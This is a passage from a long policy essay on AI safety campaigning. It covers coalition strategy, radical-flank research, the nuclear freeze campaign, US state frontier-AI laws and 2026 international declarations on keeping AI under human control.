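- One person expected a ban to fail and so worked on making superintelligence safe, but supported the ban as well.

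Tegmark mentioned an employee of a leading company who would have signed but feared the professional consequences. He offered to let such people sign on the condition that a certain number of their colleagues also signed. This could reduce their fear, but it would not address the other objections.

Another commenter proposed a third group of people, who are too uncertain to bet on either stopping the race or making superintelligence safe during it. They want both efforts to have enough money. A critic called this group "fake" and argued that nearly everyone who claims to belong to it in fact supports racing. The critic gave no count and admitted that the guess could be wrong.

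### Two plans instead of two sides

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, classifies work rather than people. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build safe superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Someone who works on safety inside a company can still want a treaty, even if they think one is unlikely.

The post argues that Plan 2 receives far more money, so even people who have more faith in it may do more good by giving an extra dollar to Plan 1. As an invented example, suppose a race has a 40% chance of ending well, a treaty has a 2% chance of succeeding, and a successful treaty would guarantee a good outcome. If a donation could raise the treaty's chances to 3% or the race's to 40.2%, funding the treaty would improve the overall odds by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the race, even though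 the treaty would still almost certainly fail.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* also warns that asking people which side they are on could backfire. Many safety researchers work alongside colleagues who want to win the race for status but have convinced themselves that their motive is safety. If critics treat both groups as one camp, the sincere researchers may move closer to those colleagues and become less willing to support a treaty in public.

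The plans conflict in places. A company can use its safety research as cover for racing. People who expect the race to continue may also want the most careful company to stay ahead, which means building faster. Some who doubt a pause argued that it could do harm, for example by becoming less stable the longer it lasted, so they would consider a treaty a mistake even if it were achievable.

The division seems to have hardened less than its critics feared. Nine months after Tegmark's post, employees of the leading companies asked in *Pacing the Frontier* for help with the international coordination that Plan 1 needs.

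### Leaving members free

A coalition can avoid some of these losses by asking its members to agree on less. MIRI refuses to bundle a ban on superintelligence with other demands, so its allies can disagree about everything else. A coalition with a long list of principles could let each organisation mark the ones it endorses. That would also show which kind of control each member wants and stop politicians from treating a signature as support for all 33 principles or for none.

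The coalition could also replace the veto with a right to stand aside. It would take a position only when every member agreed, but any member could support or oppose a bill in its own name. In the invented example, the safety group could lobby for the audits while the parents lobbied against them, and both could keep campaigning together for labels. Members could also tell legislators in advance which losses they would never accept. If Trahan and Obernolte had known at the start which state laws the child-safety groups needed to keep, they might have written the narrower clause first.

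A campaign with a single demand has less room to compromise, because if its supporters are right about the danger, a weaker demand may be useless. But it can ask people to support a specific action whatever camp they belong to, including people who work on safety inside a company.

Letting coalition members take their own positions on side issues helps only when legislators can separate those issues from the shared ones. In the draft Great American AI Act, the safety rules came in exchange for preempting state laws. A safety group that was free to support the draft would still have helped cancel laws its partners had fought for, and they might have been less willing to help it the next time.

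## Whether strong demands help moderate ones: evidence from other movements

Groups can affect one another's chances of success even if they never join a coalition. A voter who has heard PauseAI call for a halt may judge another group's request for outside audits differently. This is called the radical flank effect. Leicht fears that it will hurt expert groups, but it can also help moderates.

A movement's radicals can make its moderates look reasonable by comparison, but the moderates share the blame for what the radicals do if people lump the two together. In a 1984 study of donations to American civil rights groups, the sociologist Herbert Haines concluded that radical Black organisations had led white donors to give more to moderate ones, according to Social Change Lab. But researchers can rarely establish cause and effect from historical records, since radicals may also turn to drastic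 methods because moderates are already winning support.

### Radical demands and radical tactics

Experiments can avoid this problem. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments that varied a group's demands separately from its tactics. Participants read about one group, whose demand and tactics were assigned at random, and then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same.

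The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. The radical demand was to end all human use of animals for food, and the moderate one was to improve factory farms and eat less meat. The radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood, and some activists advocated violence. In the second experiment, with 1,656 people, the radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and heating within 15 years. The radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

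The table shows average support for the moderate group.

| What participants had read about the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.8 in the second. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. With a gain of this size, a typical person who had read about radical tactics was more supportive of the moderates than about 56% of those who had read about peaceful ones. Radical demands had no reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

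PauseAI most resembles the second row, with a strong demand and peaceful tactics. Support there was slightly higher than in the first row, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The climate results are also compatible with radical demands raising support by up to about three points, nearly as much as the tactics did. So the experiments show that any benefit to moderates from strong demands is probably modest, but they don't show that there is none.

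Radical demands reduced support for the groups that made them. In the animal rights experiment, that support fell from 4.46 to 2.53, twice the drop that radical tactics caused. PauseAI may lose less support, because most voters accept a pause when pollsters offer it alone, whereas few people want to outlaw meat. But if the public doesn't find a pause radical, demanding one is also less likely to make audits seem moderate by comparison.

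Other evidence is more favourable to strong demands. In six survey experiments on American politics, adding an extreme proposal made a milder one on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. Those experiments compared policies, whereas Simpson and colleagues asked about organisations. A legislator choosing between a pause and compulsory testing is comparing policies, so the bargaining argument for opening with a pause may hold even if PauseAI doesn't make other groups more popular.

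Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favoured a positive result. Participants encountered the two groups within minutes of each other, which invites comparison. In real life, weeks may pass between those encounters, and opponents may use that time to tell people that the two groups are the same.

### A week on the M25

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a working week. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after, and published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

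The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness.

Social Change Lab considers this a clear positive effect, but it can't be large. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, which at that rate would add about 0.02 points of support. Support actually rose by 0.06 points, so even if the link is causal, about two thirds of the rise came from something else. One possible cause is COP27, the United Nations climate conference, which took place during the same fortnight. The lab also didn't assign anyone to hear about the blockade, so people who followed the news closely may have learned more about both groups.

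Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies. The estimate was slightly negative, though this could easily be due to chance. For AI campaigners, this matters more than any organisation's popularity, because a safety institute gains little from having more admirers if support for its bill doesn't grow. The lab is more optimistic about behaviour, reporting in Big Issue that people exposed to the protests were also more likely to volunteer, donate or contact their member of parliament.

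### Later tests and a failed replication

Researchers have since looked for the effect in several countries, with mixed results. The largest study, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, used a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Each person saw one of four protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, or no protest. Extreme protests did not increase support for a moderate group. They reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme protests reduced it by more.

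*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) compared a demonstration in a park beside the German transport ministry with one that blocked the street next to it. Support for the protesters' actions fell from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale. Support for their demands didn't change, and neither did feelings towards Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate group. But the participants were volunteers who leaned left, and years of news about road blockades may already have fixed their opinions.

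*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest positive effect. Participants read about two student groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. When one group harassed people and injured a security guard, support for the peaceful group was 0.50 standard deviations higher. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the experiment with 127 Americans and found a difference of 0.03. This is good evidence against an effect as large as the original, but only weak evidence against one as small as Simpson and colleagues found, which would take about 1,600 people to detect reliably.

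An Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults may explain some of the disagreement. The paper, *They're going too far*, reports that a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them.

| Study | Participants | Radical tactics | Effect on the moderate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, climate experiment | 1,656 | Damaging property, throwing stones at cars | Up 0.14 standard deviations |
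| Social Change Lab | 1,415 in Britain | Blocking a motorway | Slightly up, cause uncertain |
| Dasch and colleagues, first experiment | 485 | Harassment, injuring a guard | Up 0.50 standard deviations |
| Kane | 127 in the United States | The same | None found |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 in France | Occupation, blockade, damage | None found |
| Joly and colleagues | 1,698 in Germany | Blocking a street | None found |
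| *They’re going too far* | 1,407 in Austria | Radical climate protest | Up only if the moderates kept their distance |

In these studies, radicals nearly always lose support, but the findings differ on whether support for their cause also falls. In five of the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), people who disliked a protest also became less supportive of its central aim. Two smaller studies in Australia and Britain, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), found no such effect. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, concluded that radicals can help or harm moderates, and that harm is more likely when radicals use violence.

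None of these studies concerns AI, and nearly all of them vary the activists' tactics. They are therefore most relevant to activists who might block or damage a data centre, and offer much less guidance on a group that marches peacefully and asks for a treaty.

### Can people tell the groups apart?

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates as long as nobody can link the two. He thinks such separation is very unlikely in AI safety, where the same donors and training programmes would support both. He wrote in 2025 that Trump administration officials were already tracking the field's funding and dismissing advice they could trace to its major donors. He also recalls how much AI safety suffered from the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and donor convicted of fraud, even though the press gave the connection little attention.

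The Austrian experiment supports Leicht's premise that distance matters, but it tested what moderates said about radicals, not the effect of shared funding. Most voters don't know who funds an AI safety group, but congressional staff, journalists and industry lobbyists can quickly find out. Shared funding therefore probably threatens a group's reputation in Washington more than its standing with the public.

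Campaigners can put some distance between themselves and others in the movement through what they say and whom they employ. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down the laboratories a "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want such AI shut down. PauseAI also broke with PauseAI US, although their nearly identical names make the two groups hard to tell apart.

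A moderate group can condemn violence without condemning a pause. Attacking the pause as well may make the group look more reasonable, but it also makes a pause less likely, which works against the group's own aims if it privately hopes for one.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to the city to kill the head of an AI company (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

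Officials say the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home wrote of AI causing "impending extinction" and threatened other AI executives (Newsmax, *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home*, 2026). In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures on AI (WTOP News, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). On 8 July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). At that stage no court had ruled on whether he did it or why.

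His known link to organised campaigning is weak. PauseAI, which forbids violence, said that he had no role in the group. He had joined its public forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as ambiguous. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack.

The attack is a hard test of whether people separate a movement from someone who shares its fears. The experiments offer little help because they described groups that chose their tactics, and nobody has shown that any group had a part in this attack. Attempted murder is also far more serious than anything in those studies. No published poll measured support for AI rules just before and just after the attack. A large majority supported guardrails in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, which rules out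 a collapse in support but not a smaller loss.

Many people online cheered the attack. Transformer noted that they mostly came from outside AI safety, whose members quickly condemned it. The article argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do than attack executives, and points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not produced a wave of violence against oil companies. That is plausible, but one case can't show whether a larger movement would have prevented this attack or inspired more.

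### The nuclear freeze

In the American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, the broad coalition itself demanded a halt, whereas in the earlier examples the strong demand came from a movement's fringe.

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote the nuclear freeze movement's founding text, the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, in 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" and on the missiles and new aircraft meant to carry them. Reductions would come after the freeze.

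Forsberg wanted to give a divided peace movement a single demand. Pacifists wanted disarmament and arms control experts wanted careful treaties, but both could accept a freeze as a first step. Because the freeze was mutual, opponents could not fairly call it surrender. It was also simple enough for a town meeting to vote on without studying missile ranges. Most outside estimates put the American and Soviet arsenals at roughly equal strength, so a halt would not obviously leave either country behind, although the Reagan administration disputed this.

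Events also helped the nuclear freeze campaign. The Senate had never ratified SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and Ronald Reagan was expanding the arsenal while some of his officials talked about surviving a nuclear war. In November 1980, voters in western Massachusetts backed the freeze in a local ballot, and it won in most of the towns that chose Reagan for president the same day. By the spring of 1982, about 160 Vermont town meetings had endorsed it.

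On 12 June 1982, a crowd filled Central Park in New York and the streets around it. Organisers and many historians put its size at up to a million. Two days later, police arrested more than 1,600 people who were blockading the United Nations missions of the nuclear powers. The anti-nuclear movement had its own radical flank, but the blockaders differed from the marchers mostly in tactics.

That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states. It passed in all but Arizona, with about 60% of the total vote. These votes were advisory, so people could support a freeze without having to live with the consequences. Polls at the time found more than 70% in favour, but support fell well below half when pollsters asked people to suppose that the Soviet Union would end up ahead or could cheat undetected. A demand for an AI pause could lose voters in the same way if opponents persuaded them that China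 would keep going.

### How politicians softened it

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield brought the nuclear freeze to Congress in March 1982. Forsberg's text had called on the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt a freeze, but the senators' resolution asked them to decide "when and how" to achieve one, which left room for years of negotiation. A rival resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, which Reagan supported, called for a freeze at equal and much lower levels. It let the United States keep building weapons until the Soviet Union agreed to those levels, so a senator could now support both a "freeze" and new missiles.

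The House rejected the campaign's freeze resolution in August 1982, by 204 votes to 202. After that year's election, it passed a version on 4 May 1983, by 278 to 149. This version was nonbinding, and members had added an amendment under which the freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time. Three weeks later the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. Many members voted for both the resolution and the MX money. The Senate rejected the freeze that October.

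The campaign's demand was so popular that politicians found it safer to endorse than to oppose. But they gave up nothing by endorsing it until they had to vote on a particular missile. The Catholic bishops were firmer about wording. When a draft of their 1983 letter on war and peace replaced "halt" with "curb", they voted to put "halt" back.

### What historians credit it with

The two countries never adopted a freeze. Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, and the United States kept testing nuclear weapons until 1992.

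Even so, some scholars give the campaign substantial credit for the negotiations that followed. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan, who had been hostile to arms control, towards negotiation. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf reaches a similar conclusion about the start of talks on long-range weapons in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998). The timing fits this account, since Reagan first declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, a month after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, and proposed the talks in May.

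Later achievements are harder to attribute to the freeze campaign. In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By then the campaign had faded, and Gorbachev had come to power with his own reasons to cut military spending. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), traces Reagan's part to a personal hatred of nuclear weapons that long predated the freeze. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the sociologist David Meyer stresses that politicians weakened the movement by taking up its language.

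The freeze campaign most plausibly made it politically damaging to refuse to negotiate. The demand for a halt led to talks, and the talks eventually led to deep cuts in one class of weapon, though a change of leader in Moscow helped a good deal. This offers some encouragement to campaigners who open with a strong demand, but the cuts took years, and weapons development continued throughout.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

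People knew from photographs of Hiroshima what nuclear weapons could do, and both governments agreed that a full exchange would be a catastrophe. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and experts disagree about whether it would be dangerous. Ordinary people also had no use for warheads, whereas many voters use AI at work and would notice if it stopped improving.

Verification is harder for AI in some respects. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and seismometers could detect all but the smallest underground tests. The two governments had also spent a decade working out such checks in earlier treaties. Critics pointed out that a freeze on producing warheads would have been harder to verify. Inspectors could find a large AI data centre as easily as a silo, but from outside they could not tell whether its chips were training a more powerful model or serving customers with an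 old one. A developer can also copy a finished model, which is not possible with a missile.

A six-year delay could also be more dangerous with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. The superpowers already had enough warheads in 1980 to destroy each other, so each extra year of building added relatively little to the danger. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, one more training run could matter more than all the previous ones, and talks that began while companies kept training might come too late.

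The weapons also had only one customer in each country, the government. American companies built missiles for profit and lobbied to keep building them, but Congress could stop the MX by refusing to pay for it. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop a training run.

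## What the two approaches have achieved in law and diplomacy

No legislature has passed a law that would stop a training run. Three American states have passed milder laws on frontier AI, the Senate has refused to suspend state AI laws, and governments have signed declarations on keeping AI under human control. Several of these results predate both the Pro-Human AI Declaration and the call to prohibit superintelligence, so neither can have caused them.

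### The veto of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. By the time it reached the governor, it covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It set no limit on how capable a model could become.

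Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety backed the bill from the start. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. That August, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

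Both houses passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a "false sense of security".

Some supporters of a pause treat the veto as proof that asking for less than a pause achieves little. They want campaigners to make a pause politically thinkable, even if the eventual law is milder.

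They are right that a modest bill did not placate OpenAI, Google or Meta. But Wiener's concessions did win over Anthropic, and the bill came within one signature of becoming law, closer than any pause has come. Calling the bill modest also understates it, since it could have kept a finished model off the market. A year later Newsom signed a weaker bill that applied to the same very large models, so his stated objection to singling out large models can't have been his whole reason for vetoing the first one. The first bill's strength probably mattered too.

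### Three laws that passed

That weaker bill was SB 53, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which followed a report by experts Newsom had appointed after the veto. In June, New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which according to the law firm Morrison Foerster is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

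| Bill | Outcome | Main duties on large developers | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk | Yearly |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents within 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
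| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Yearly from 2028 |

None of the three laws limits a model's capability or the computation a company may use to train it, so all three fall far short of a pause. SB 53 turns a company's promises into legal duties, so a developer whose plan says it will stop at some level of danger could face a fine for carrying on. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a company counts as large. The company can also rewrite its plan, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

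The dates help show who deserves credit. Newsom signed SB 53 three weeks before the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and New York's law came before the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The 2023 pause letter and PauseAI's early protests preceded both laws and could have made disclosure rules look mild by comparison. But a few legislators and small expert groups did the most visible work on these bills, which is closer to Leicht's model than to a mass movement. New York's sponsors also rewrote their law to resemble California's, and Illinois could build on both, so the three laws are not separate successes.

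### How the moratorium fell

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Several different groups opposed the clause over the next seven weeks.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, ask Congress to drop the clause |
| 22 May | The House passes the budget bill, including the clause, by one vote |
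| 3 June | 260 state legislators object; Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene says she voted for the bill without knowing about the clause |
| 5 June | Senator Ted Cruz rewrites the clause as a condition on federal broadband money; Dario Amodei argues against a moratorium in the *New York Times* |
| 27 June | Seventeen Republican governors ask for its removal |
| 29 June | Senator Marsha Blackburn agrees to a five-year version with exceptions |
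| 30 June | Blackburn abandons the deal |
| 1 July | The Senate strikes the clause by 99 votes to 1 |

Cruz tied the clause to broadband money because the budget bill could pass with a simple majority only if its contents concerned the budget. His deal with Blackburn exempted laws on child safety and on the use of artists' voices and likenesses, which mattered to her because her state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect musicians. But a law would be exempt only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Child-safety groups said this condition would make the exemptions worthless, and Steve Bannon and his allies attacked the deal from the right. A day later Blackburn withdrew, saying the clause could let technology companies go on exploiting children, creators and conservatives. She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to strike it.

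The opposition was less united than the final count suggests. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so opponents needed only four Republicans. Josh Hawley and a few others had already objected, and the clause was lost once Blackburn changed sides. Senators who had supported it then had little reason to defend it. Even Cruz voted to strike it, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

The groups that could persuade a handful of Republican senators therefore deserve the most credit. The populist right could threaten those senators with their own voters. Child-safety groups had influence with Blackburn, who had spent years on a bill to protect children online, and their criticism reached her in the hours when she was deciding. The governors and attorneys general made it easier for a Republican to vote against the clause without seeming to side with Democrats. Nobody can divide the credit precisely,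 because all these groups were opposing the clause in the same week.

AI safety groups also wrote letters and lobbied, but Blackburn's explanation doesn't mention their main concern. Leicht thinks PauseAI's part "paled dramatically" beside the push that Bannon led. That view helps his case against building a movement, so he had a reason to play down PauseAI's part, but the order of events fits his account.

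The vote was broad, and coalition builders sometimes use it as a model. It also fits the case for making a single demand, since everyone was asking the Senate to delete one clause.

### Why a coalition that can block may not be able to enact

Opponents of the moratorium never had to agree on what states should do with the power they kept. To pass a law, a coalition must agree on a text, and each clause can give some member a reason to leave. Opponents can also stop the bill by winning at any one stage. A bill with an independent 70% chance of surviving each of five stages would become law about one time in six.

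According to Leicht, the alliance of 2025 is very good at mobilising against things, but its members agree little on substance and it is hard to redirect. Their fight over the Great American AI Act supports this view. He expects any AI bill in 2027 to need 60 Senate votes and the support of a divided government, so both parties will need their own reasons to back it.

He also takes seriously an argument for keeping the alliance together. Democrats are the party most likely to regulate technology, and few of them can win against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion at once. A safety group that wants a law may therefore have to accept these partners' terms. The Democratic victory in November 2026 strengthens this argument, although Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes.

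Blocking a proposal also doesn't settle the matter for long. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and six months later the Great American AI Act brought preemption back to Congress.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran for Congress in Manhattan. The safety network Public First backed him, and Leading the Future spent heavily against him. In June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. Leicht cites this expensive defeat as a warning.

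The result is weak evidence about the effect of either side's money. Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start, as Leicht points out, so Leading the Future can't show that it caused Bores's defeat. Public First can't show that its money helped him much either, though the attention made him better known. He might have done worse without its help, or better if neither side had spent anything. The primary also wasn't a vote on a pause, since Bores was known for a law on safety plans.

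Leicht thinks expensive fights of this kind are scaring candidates away from AI, and reports that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on it. Later events suggest any effect was limited. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after the primary, and in September possible presidential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in, which happened in the meantime, may have outweighed any fear of such fights.

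### Bills for a pause, a ban and a halt to data centres

Congress now has bills for both a pause and a prohibition. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both versions went to committee.

The pause in the House bill would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about twice that in 2023. Until the department had its staff and rules, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any such system, or deploy one they had not yet released. The pause is stricter than the temporary ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll, which would have stopped only models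 more powerful than existing ones.

Someone who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a court action to dissolve them, which the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Even so, some people at the leading companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, told the Los Angeles Times that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

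The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democrats' agenda from the first day of the next Congress. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Proposals to halt data centres have come closer to becoming law. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a national moratorium on new AI data centres, which Congress has not passed. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centres in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project in the town of Jay. In November voters across the country considered about 45 local ballot measures on data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according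 to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

Landes attributes these local votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so PauseAI and its allies would be wrong to count them as their own. The votes can slow the industry by making sites harder to find, but a company that can't build in one county can train the same model in another. They do show that people will vote for a halt when they can see what it would stop and their own town has the power to stop it.

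### The September calls at the United Nations

Diplomats have adopted the language of human control much more readily than the demand for a halt. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signers represent 20 countries and the European Commission, and include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore.

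The text declares that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also invites UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This last function resembles the Existential Risk Observatory's idea of a trigger agreed in advance, except that crossing the threshold would lead to a meeting rather than a pause.

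The call is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Enikos' *AI*, drawing on an interview with Politico, reports that Stubb would prefer an agency within the UN system, like the one that inspects nuclear sites. He wanted to leave open whether it would belong to the UN so that nobody would reject it for that reason alone, which was probably a reference to Trump.

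António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI the next day, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the week's speeches but wanted every country to go further at once. It called for licences before development as well as before release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

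The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. With less than a month left, they had not reached an agreement.

### Paris and Bridgetown

France and Britain joined the next text. On 9 November Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The list of signers grew quickly. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone are among the additions, and the Japanese company Sakana AI is no longer included. Two weeks later Macron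 spoke of 18 leaders and 11 heads of AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

The companies promised to disclose their models' known risks and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and everyone promised to share warnings about serious incidents.

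The Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Its firmest commitment is to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country without such standards. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Macron later suggested enforcing it by making acceptance of its principles a condition for selling in a country's market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Paris Call doesn't include such a condition, though the European Union is probably a large enough market for one to matter.

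Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with credible independent oversight. This gave governments a deadline, which the Paris Call lacked. But dpa-AFX quotes the formal request as one to "begin discussions". Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline. He said the aim was "not to stop innovation".

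The Bridgetown summit treated AI safety and access to AI together. Participants supported keeping frontier models under human control, but also wanted shared regional pools of computing power and more investment in poorer countries. Many governments have no frontier company to restrain and worry more about missing the benefits, so their support may depend on an offer of chips.

### Finding out what caused what

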